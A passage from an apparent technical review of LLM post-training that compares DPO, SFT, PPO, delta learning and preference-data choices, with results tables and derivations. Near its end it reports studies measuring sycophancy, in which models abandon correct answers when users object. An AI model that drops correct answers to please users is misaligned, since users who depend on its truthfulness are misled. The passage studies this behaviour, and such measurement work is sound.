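| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched Tülu 3's data. The comparison favors the weak pairs a little, because the researchers tuned the settings for their own runs but used the released Tülu 3 model as it was. The "weak" model, Qwen 2.5 3B, is also much stronger at math than the SFT checkpoint. It scores 63.1 on MATH, compared with the checkpoint's 31.2, although their averages are about the same. The gain on MATH, to 42.6, could therefore come from learning a stronger model's methods.

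Other results are harder to explain that way. Training the checkpoint to prefer Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers over the 0.5B model's raised its GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8, even though the 1.5B model itself scores only 66.2.

The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o rating each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the rating gap between the two models widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The checkpoint got worse when the 72B model's answers were preferred over those of the 32B or 14B model. In both runs, the chosen and rejected answers became less likely. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, since DPO is then making good answers less likely.

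### Why weak teachers can improve a stronger student

The paper also proves a version of the claim for a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups with a straight boundary. Each classifier has a weight vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of this angle for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training moves the student toward the first teacher and away from the second. It can improve the student if

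$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\varepsilon > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better of the two, even if both are poor, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term is noise, where $\varepsilon$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's own errors.

For example, a student with $\alpha_0=0.8$ is right about 80% of the time, and teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 are right about 67% and 60% of the time. The signal is $0.2\times0.36=0.072$, so the student can improve as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.09. With many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so $\varepsilon$ is near zero. The assumption that the directions are unrelated may not hold for language models, because models trained on similar text may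 share errors, and two models from one family may differ in some consistent way that has nothing to do with quality.

OLMo 3 is the largest test of delta learning so far, but it doesn't test the claim about weak data, because the chosen answers came from a model stronger than the one being trained. That model, Qwen3 32B, averaged 83.2 on ten tests, compared with 70.3 for the development SFT checkpoint and 35.1 for the model that supplied the rejected answers. Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning for the Think models partly because building pairs with a judge requires answers from a varied pool of models, and few open models that write out their reasoning were available. For the Instruct models, they had more models to choose from and found that pairs judged by GPT-4.1 added to the gains from delta learning.

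### Better chosen answers or a wider gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, which seems to contradict delta learning. They also trained Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then built pairs from different ranks.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled, %) | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K |
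| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

Replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while replacing good rejected answers with the worst added 2.9. Better chosen answers also widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, so a second experiment tested the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held roughly constant, and a wider gap added only about 1 point when the chosen answers stayed the same.

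The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both find that widening an already large gap between the chosen and rejected answers achieves little. Pan and colleagues also found that training on only the low/worst pairs, in which both answers are poor, doubled the AlpacaEval score.

The two papers disagree about whether chosen answers should be much better than the model's own. In the delta learning experiments, improving the chosen answers beyond the model's level hardly raised the average score on 11 tests. Pan and colleagues saw steady gains from better chosen answers, but mostly on AlpacaEval, while GSM8K scores moved by about a point. A reward model had picked their best answers, and it may rate answers much as AlpacaEval's judge does. Chat scores may depend heavily on the chosen answers and most other scores much less, but neither paper tests this directly.

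The prompts also made a large difference. With 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations written by volunteers, the best pairs raised the AlpacaEval score only to 20.9%, and every version lowered the IFEval score.

### When one model writes every chosen answer

Pan and colleagues derived a formula that helps explain both the success of delta learning and its main risk. Suppose the chosen answers come from one distribution, $\pi_+$, and the rejected ones come independently from another, $\pi_-$. The ideal result of DPO is then

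$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In effect, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio: how often the source of the chosen answers would write it, divided by how often the source of the rejected answers would. If a large model writes all the chosen answers and a small one writes all the rejected ones, training rewards correct reasoning because the large model produces more of it, but it also rewards anything else the large model does more often, such as using headings. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is raised to the power of 10, so if the large model is twice as likely as the small one to write an answer, that answer's probability relative to one that both models write equally often grows about a thousandfold.

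*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* measures how easily such habits give away the label. If a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers have some feature, and a fraction $p_r$ of the rejected model's do, then someone who looks only at that feature can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the large model uses headings in 80% of its math answers and the small one in 20%, headings alone identify the chosen answer 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, but using many models does, because a model that often uses headings will then sometimes produce the rejected answer.

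The researchers then took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, repeating this for several pairs. On four tests, DPO on the original data raised the OLMo 2 1B SFT checkpoint's score by an average of 4.8 points, while DPO on the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from single-pair data or got worse.

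During training, the models were about 27 percentage points more accurate at separating chosen from rejected answers on the single-pair data, but they did no better on the tests. This is consistent with their learning to recognize the large model's style. Drawing answers from nine models, still with no judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested, but results were still well below those from the original data. Part of the original data's advantage may therefore come from the judge or from better answers.

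The October 2026 study trained none of the same models as the earlier paper, so its result is not a failed replication. Its models were smaller or older, and six of the seven were already chat models before training began. OLMo 3 also gained on most tests from single-pair data. Most likely, the method works in some settings but is less dependable than judged data from many models. It may also have side effects that capability tests miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3 7B became more sycophantic with delta-learning pairs than with judged ones.

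### PPO, fresh answers and variants of DPO

Comparisons of PPO and DPO have found little difference between them. Ivison and colleagues found a small advantage for PPO. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the comparison for Tülu 3, with the same prompts for both methods, PPO scored slightly lower. They had trained its reward model only once, without trying to improve it, so more work might have reversed the result. But PPO already took 14 times as much machine time as DPO for about the same score, so the team used DPO for most of its experiments.

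In theory, PPO's main advantage is that it learns from fresh answers by the current model. DPO can get some of this benefit with less compute by including a few of the model's own answers in its pairs. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy, using the model's own answers as the rejected ones, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Doubling the share to 20% gave no further gain. When the chosen answers were poor, the AlpacaEval gain was only about 2 points.

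*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison of algorithms, with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. All the methods used the same code and GSM8K's training problems. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Instruct model) | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT on reference solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
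| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 58.0% | – |

SGRPO samples several answers to each problem during training and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a 1.5B-parameter model, it beat DPO by 9 points. This is some evidence that learning from newly sampled answers helps, but two closely related online methods reached only 39.6% and 5.2%, so sampling during training does not guarantee a good result.

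The ranking of methods changed with model size. SimPO was the worst method in the table at 1.5B and the best at 7B, where SFT barely improved on the starting model. Formatting explains part of the reversal, because the strict scoring rule counted only answers in the expected format, and the 7B SFT model lost about 4 points for answers in other formats.

Li also compared the original DPO with 19 modified versions at 1.5B, running each five times. None beat the original by a statistically significant margin, and only SimPO was significantly worse. This is a reason to be cautious about the many papers that announce a better loss, but it doesn't show that all the losses are equivalent. ORPO, which combines an SFT loss with a preference term, scored 4 points higher than DPO, and the difference wasn't significant only because Li had corrected for making 19 comparisons.

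SimPO's poor score may also be due to its settings. Li used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 for every method, although SimPO averages over tokens and normally needs a much larger value. Lambert and colleagues had tried 2 and 10.

The choice of method hardly mattered outside the training task. At 1.5B parameters, five methods differed by 19 points on GSM8K, the training task, but by only about half a point on MATH and on a set of general reasoning tests. A researcher who tests a new loss only on the training task could easily overestimate its value.

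### How training settings change the ranking

The evidence suggests that the gain depends more on the preference data than on the algorithm. Switching datasets while keeping the algorithm fixed changed the average score by up to 9.5 points in Ivison and colleagues' tests and by 2.5 to 4 points in Djuhera and colleagues' tests. PPO and DPO differed by only about a point on the same data, and most DPO variants were hard to distinguish from the original.

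Training settings can change which preference dataset looks best. Lambert and colleagues ran DPO on a 70B model with their final data mix and with a smaller mix built largely around UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller mix scored 72.7 and the final mix scored 71.1. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, the final mix scored 74.4, the highest of the four results, and the smaller mix scored 71.2.

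The model's architecture can matter in the same way. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO with the preference data used for OLMo 3 Think 7B, which at first made the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and its training used two mechanisms to spread the work evenly among them. The report found that switching both off during DPO let the model become more helpful without losing reasoning ability. The same recipe had worked on an ordinary model without this change.

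Djuhera and colleagues used one group of settings for all their datasets, and Li used one for nearly all the algorithms. This keeps the comparisons consistent but favors whichever dataset or algorithm suits those settings. Separate tuning could erase a lead of a point or two, but it is much less likely to undo a 34-point fall in safety or a 13-point gain in programming, both of which came from changing the data.

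## Could more or better supervised fine-tuning do the same?

The evidence mostly suggests that SFT would not have produced the same gains in chat quality, even with the same extra data and computation as the preference stage. Once a developer has about a thousand examples, preference pairs are usually a better use of the remaining budget than more answers to imitate. SFT does much better on narrow tasks with one right answer, where it sometimes matches or beats DPO.

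### What comparisons add to examples

Comparisons can mark one acceptable answer as better than another. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but rambling, and C is wrong. The table shows the ideal results of SFT on equal numbers of A and B, and of preference training on comparisons in which judges choose A over B 80% of the time.

| Answer | Before | SFT on A and B | Preference for A over B |
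| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct and clear) | 30% | 50% | 57% |
| B (correct but rambling) | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | 0% | 19% |

(The example sets $\beta$ to 1 and assumes that training can adjust each answer's score separately.)

SFT eliminates the wrong answer, C, but can't favor A over the rambling answer, B. Preference training makes A four times as likely relative to B as it was before, but hardly changes the probability of C, which is in none of the pairs. SFT on A alone would also favor A over B, but it would treat B as no better than C.

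Comparisons also judge an answer as a whole. The SFT loss is a sum over tokens, so the digit that makes a 200-token solution right or wrong is only one term in 200. A judge can reject the whole solution because of that digit. If the two solutions in a pair are identical for their first 150 tokens, the log-probabilities of those tokens cancel in the DPO margin, and the loss depends only on what comes after. (Very similar pairs are also the ones most prone to likelihood displacement.)

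Finally, comparisons can cover the model's own mistakes. In SFT, the model learns to continue answers that someone else wrote, but when it answers a user, it has to continue its own text, including any errors. A judge who compares answers sampled from the model can mark down those errors. This advantage requires on-policy data, which Zephyr didn't use, so it can't explain Zephyr's gains.

All of this depends on reliable labels. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* reports that many pairs in its data had two answers that seemed equally harmful, and it partly attributes DPO's failure to beat SFT to such pairs.

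### SFT on the chosen answers

The most direct control is to run SFT on the chosen answers from the pairs used for DPO. For both Zephyr and OLMo 3, this lowered scores, while DPO raised them. Geng and Lambert (2026) give another example in *Research in the Wild*, a talk about delta learning and OLMo 3. The Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint scored 76.0% on GSM8K. Further SFT on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered this to 70.3%, and SFT on answers from a 1-billion-parameter one lowered it to 46.4%. Using DPO instead, with the larger Llama model's answers as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected, raised the score to 81.5%.

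The 3B model itself scored only 75.7%, so there was little to learn from imitating its answers. That can't explain OLMo 3's result, because a much stronger model wrote the chosen answers. The OLMo 3 checkpoint had already trained on many strong answers, so perhaps the change in style hurt more than the extra examples helped, but this is a guess.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider range of methods on simple decision problems, synthetic language tasks and two standard preference datasets. It classified them by whether they sample new answers during training and whether they lower the probability of bad ones. DPO does only the second, while PPO samples new answers and lowers the probability of those that score below average. Methods with either feature generally worked better than running SFT on the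 preferred answers, and combining the two features brought further gains.

Their explanation is that SFT pushes up the probability of every good answer in the data, so it is slow to concentrate on any of them. The other methods can quickly move probability to a few high-scoring answers. This matters most when the starting model rarely gives the best answers, while SFT can work well if the model is already likely to give them.

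In one setup, DPO nearly turns into SFT. Pan and colleagues analyze a version of DPO in which the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training, every margin $m$ is zero and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. The second gradient averages to zero over answers sampled from the model, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. This leaves $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, the SFT gradient on the chosen answer multiplied by a constant. Later steps differ somewhat because the weights begin to vary between pairs.

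The rejected answers add so little here because nobody selected them for being bad. They are typical answers from the model, some good and some bad. A rejected answer does carry information if a judge picked it as the worse of two samples.

The effect of DPO also depends on $\beta$. Pan and colleagues derive the ideal DPO model for the case where rejected answers are drawn from the reference model. With a $\beta$ of 1, this model matches the source of the chosen answers, which is also what SFT aims for. With the more common value of 0.1, it differs from the reference model in the same direction as that source, but by much more.

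### SFT on the model's own best answers

Rejection sampling combines SFT with preference data. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the preference data scores them, and SFT trains the model on the highest-scoring one. Developers can repeat the process with the improved model. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, but the preference data determines which answers the model is trained on.

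In principle, this can improve a model very quickly. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the scoring is perfect, the best of $N$ answers is correct with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the best of 16 answers is correct 15% of the time. If SFT on these selected answers then raised the model's own success rate to 15%, the best of 16 new answers would be correct 92% of the time. Real reward models make mistakes, and a model won't perfectly reproduce the success rate of its selected answers. But the calculation shows that reinforcing good answers alone can improve a model a lot, though it requires generating 16 answers per problem and discarding 15.

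Tajwar and colleagues classify repeated rejection sampling as a method that draws new answers but doesn't train the model to make bad ones less likely. Their general findings suggest that it should work better than SFT on a fixed set of chosen answers, but worse than methods that both draw new answers and make bad ones less likely. It can also cause the same side effects as other preference training, since it was the main method that caused forgetting in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*.

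### Dividing a fixed data budget

Imitating the chosen answers may not be the best use of SFT, because a developer with money for more data could buy better examples. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested this choice more directly in *Balancing the Budget*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on between 100 and 20,000 examples, using 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of them for SFT and the rest for DPO. They trained separate models for summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. Including extra tests on smaller models and another preference method, the study involved more than 1,000 training runs.

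With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more examples, results were usually best when most of them were preference data. On all four tasks except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT worked as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Removing SFT entirely worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. DPO encouraged some reasoning but didn't teach the required format, probably because its loss discourages large departures from the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ helped a little. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first worked much better, improving results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

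These comparisons count one preference pair as equal to one example answer, although a pair contains two answers, so Raghavendra and colleagues also compared costs. Their synthetic mathematics data cost $0.0023 per example answer and $0.0011 per preference label. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per answer and $0.67 per preference. At these prices, preference data was still the better purchase after some initial SFT. More SFT was better only for small budgets or if an example answer cost much less than a preference label.

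This is the best evidence that more SFT is not a full substitute for preference training, but it has limits. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the team trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). GPT-4o wrote the mathematics data and judged the summarization and helpfulness tests. The study also trained for one task at a time, so it doesn't show the best split between the two methods for a general chat model such as Tülu 3.

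### Where DPO added little to SFT

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found only small gains from DPO in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The model's main task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

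The gain of 0.18 points is about 73 more correct answers out of 40,430. Feng and Yang ran each version once and picked the best epoch using those same questions, so this is very weak evidence that DPO helped. When they trained with LoRA instead of updating all the weights, DPO's gain was larger, from 87.70% to 88.48%.

The task could hardly have shown a large difference, because it has only two possible answers and marking one as right already marks the other as wrong. Let $d$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The two losses are then

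$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=\log(1+e^{-d}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log(1+e^{-\beta d})$$

where the DPO loss is the version printed in the paper, which leaves out the reference model. Apart from the factor $\beta$, they are the same function. This also explains why DPO worked almost as well without SFT here, although it had failed without SFT in chat models.

Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen answers and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. DPO raised the similarity to the originals by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale. The training sets had only 65 to 325 pairs, and the test had 12 poems, so the result is weak evidence of how DPO performs with a normal amount of data.

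In Li's comparison on GSM8K, SFT also beat DPO on a somewhat larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but DPO won at 7 billion.

Adding DPO after SFT has mixed results on open-ended prompts too. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares several teams' models after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO. On 100 prompts from other teams, one team's SFT model won 11% of comparisons and its DPO model won 9%, and the rest were ties or failures by both. For a second team, the DPO model won 40% and the SFT model won 22%.

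### Are a thousand examples enough?

The best-known case for doing without preference training is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully selected examples. Of these, 750 came mainly from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chat models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been through RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4.

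Zhou and colleagues explain this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

LIMA shows that careful SFT can produce a good chat model, but Zhou and colleagues never tried preference training on it, so whether that would have improved the model further is unknown. Comparing LIMA with DaVinci003 is a poor substitute for that experiment because the two started from different pretrained models. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and that training examples of this quality are hard to produce in large numbers.

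"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also reports an experiment that makes it less likely that more SFT could replace preference training. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many forum answers didn't improve its responses, according to ChatGPT's ratings, but more varied prompts and better answers did. A developer who has run out of better examples may therefore gain little from adding more of the same kind.

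*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) later found that this plateau doesn't extend to all skills. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems after fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from GSM8K's training set. With more task examples, scores kept rising in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to decline.

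GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's answers on 84.4% of the GSM8K problems, and the more accurate model's answers on only 0.24%. Training on a thousand examples can therefore win a judge's preference without teaching the model the task. This is a problem for LIMA's evidence, which also relies on overall judgments, though from people as well as a model.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis more precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by asking how short a program can be if it uses a model's weights to reach a given score on a task. The program's length includes any training data, added weights or prompt it uses. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance from models such as OLMo 3. Pretrained models sometimes needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while fully post-trained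 models needed far less. Adapting a model can therefore take very little information, but comparing pretrained and fully post-trained models doesn't separate the effects of SFT and preference training.

### Can a prompt replace both stages?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further than LIMA and did no fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, gives a pretrained model a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a chat assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, and its official SFT version averaged 4.44. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, and its official chat version, trained with SFT and RLHF, averaged 4.67. The smaller Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with URIAL (4.33) than after RLHF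 (4.47).

The same ratings include Vicuna 7B, which other developers made from Llama 2 7B with SFT alone. It averaged 4.46, almost identical to Meta's RLHF version. Vicuna scored higher on helpfulness (4.43 against 4.10) but lower on safety (4.60 against 5.00). SFT with different data can therefore match the overall rating of a model with a preference stage, at least when the two developers had different priorities.

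Lin and colleagues also checked how highly the pretrained model ranked each token that a chat model generated. For Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first and 92.2% ranked in the top three. Most of the others concerned style or safety, such as "However" and "cannot". But the pretrained model was given all of the chat model's preceding text, which made agreement more likely. A few tokens can also matter a great deal, since "cannot" may begin a refusal.

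URIAL did much worse in a later test on MT-Bench. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared it with official chat models on both the first question and the follow-up.

| Pretrained model | First question: URIAL / official chat model | Follow-up: URIAL / official chat model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
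| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the official models on the first question only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. With the newer models, it scored lower by a point or more. The follow-up scores were lower partly because each of URIAL's examples contains a single question. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official model's 7.73.

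Some of URIAL's success also came from the sampling settings. With the settings Lin and colleagues used, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question without examples and about 7.0 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues then used the same high-quality examples either in the prompt or for SFT. With few examples, the two methods did about equally well on the first question, but SFT was clearly better on the follow-up. Prompting can therefore replace a small amount of SFT in short exchanges. The official chat models had much more SFT as well as further training, so we can't infer from their lead how much a preference stage contributed.

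### Does a better SFT score mean a better final model?

Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the highest scores for the next stage. Geng and Lambert report that this can pick the wrong model, because one SFT model that scored lower than another ended up far ahead of it after DPO. They give no figures, so we can't tell how large or common such reversals are. Similarly, Zephyr's developers found that models trained for more than one epoch of SFT got worse with longer DPO training.

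Much more data on the same question comes from reinforcement learning in mathematics. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by RLVR, using more than a million GPU hours. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RLVR.

Repeating the SFT data was one cause of misleading SFT scores. With Mistral NeMo 12B, the SFT score rose for up to four epochs, but the post-RLVR score stopped improving after two. With Qwen3 4B, more SFT substantially raised the SFT score but lowered the post-RLVR score. A model trained on the shortest solutions also improved quickly on the tests but gained less from RLVR, probably because it learned fewer useful ways to reason.

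The SFT score still predicted the models' final ranking fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.78. Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct, predicted it better, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.98. This makes sense because RLVR can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds it. When the same data was repeated, a rising loss on examples held out from SFT was also a good warning sign.

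DPO on fixed pairs doesn't depend on the model finding good answers by itself, so pass@64 may predict its results less well. Kang and colleagues leave DPO to future work. Until someone tests this, the safest way to choose between SFT checkpoints is to give each one a short DPO run and compare the results.

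## What else changes in the model's behaviour: diversity, sycophancy and values?

Most benchmarks score one answer at a time, so they can't show whether a model gives nearly the same answer every time. They also rarely test whether the model drops a correct answer when a user objects, or which side it takes on a political question. Researchers have measured all three before and after preference training. Preference training usually narrowed the range of answers further than SFT had. It made OLMo 3 7B much more sycophantic but Tülu 3 8B slightly less so. The models' stated opinions mostly stayed as they were after SFT, unless the preference pairs contrasted opposing opinions.

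### Diversity

The best-known early result comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared SFT with RLHF on summarization and instruction following. The RLHF models did better on prompts unlike their training data, but their answers were much less diverse than the SFT models'.

The preference objective gives a reason to expect this. Suppose an SFT model is equally likely to open a story in any of five ways, and one opening has a reward 0.3 higher than the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal preference training would make that opening $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, times as likely as each alternative, so it would begin 83% of the stories even if readers would barely notice the difference in quality.

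A more recent measure, the branching factor, makes it possible to compare the stages. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

$$\text{BF} = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy (total uncertainty) of an output and $N$ is its length in tokens. In plain terms, it is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model as uncertain, on average, as it really is about its next token. A model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4. If one token has a probability of 50% and two others have 25% each, the figure is 2.8. By the same arithmetic, the five story openings shrink to an effective two.

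Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. They found that chat models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of the pretrained models they came from, and up to ten times lower at the start of an answer. To find out which training stage caused the drop, they measured OLMo 2 checkpoints on a story-writing task.

| OLMo 2 model | Drop from SFT | Drop from DPO | Total, if DPO's drop is relative to the SFT model | Total, if it is relative to the pretrained model |
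| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% | 36.7% | 40.5% |

The last two columns are there because the paper's discussion of these figures doesn't specify the baseline for DPO's percentage. Under either baseline, SFT narrowed the 7B model more than DPO did, while DPO narrowed the 13B model more. With only one model at each size, we can't tell whether size or some other difference between the training runs caused the reversal.

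They also tested a set of public checkpoints from two open-source projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, on the same task. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO then lowered it to 2.17, and PPO lowered it by about as much. (The paper gives 2.17 for PPO too, while Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes the same experiment, gives 2.19.)

DPO lowered the branching factor further, from 2.35 to 2.17, and this small drop compounds because it applies at every token. The effective number of different 100-token passages is the branching factor to the power of 100, so the drop cuts that number by a factor of about 2,900. SFT still narrowed the output far more than DPO did in this pipeline.

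Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on new answers from the updated model, avoided part of the narrowing. Yang and colleagues suggest that collecting new preferences and refreshing the reference model expose the model to answers that a fixed dataset would miss. Fresh answers can't fully explain this, because PPO also trains on them and ended up about as narrow as ordinary DPO. The refreshed reference model might matter more, but nobody has tested the two changes separately here.

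Answer length could account for some of DPO's effect. In both pretrained and chat models, the branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, because each new token limits what can plausibly follow. Preference training tends to make answers longer, so a longer story could have a lower average branching factor even if the model was no more predictable at any given point. When Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models, they ruled out this problem by cutting the outputs to equal lengths. Doing the same for the SFT and DPO checkpoints would make the comparison between them more convincing.

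A low branching factor also doesn't show what kind of variety is missing. It counts tokens, not meanings, so a model that words the same plot in many ways can score higher than one that writes different plots in a uniform style. Yang notes that the average doesn't show where the choices occur either. A model that picks one of four first words and then always continues the same way has the same two-token score as one that chooses between two words twice.

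Users can't easily recover the lost variety by sampling more randomly. Yang and colleagues gave models science and mathematics questions from MMLU and made the sampling more random. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the pretrained Llama 3 70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its chat version, which had few plausible alternatives left to sample. The chat version of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was less stable, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%. These chat models had been through both SFT and preference training, so the result doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

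A narrower range of outputs is a loss when a user wants ten different story ideas, but not when they want a sum, which should come out the same each time. Less random sampling also doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model solves, as OLMo 3's pass@k results on AIME showed.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, from August 2026, measures one form of this, in which the model gives up a correct answer when a user objects.

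The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all 49 of their models answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected without suggesting an alternative. The objection had 11 versions, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook contradicts the answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. A second set of six objections named a particular wrong option.

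| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B, no alternative named | OLMo 3 7B, wrong option named | Tülu 3 8B, no alternative named | Tülu 3 8B, wrong option named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 71.4% |
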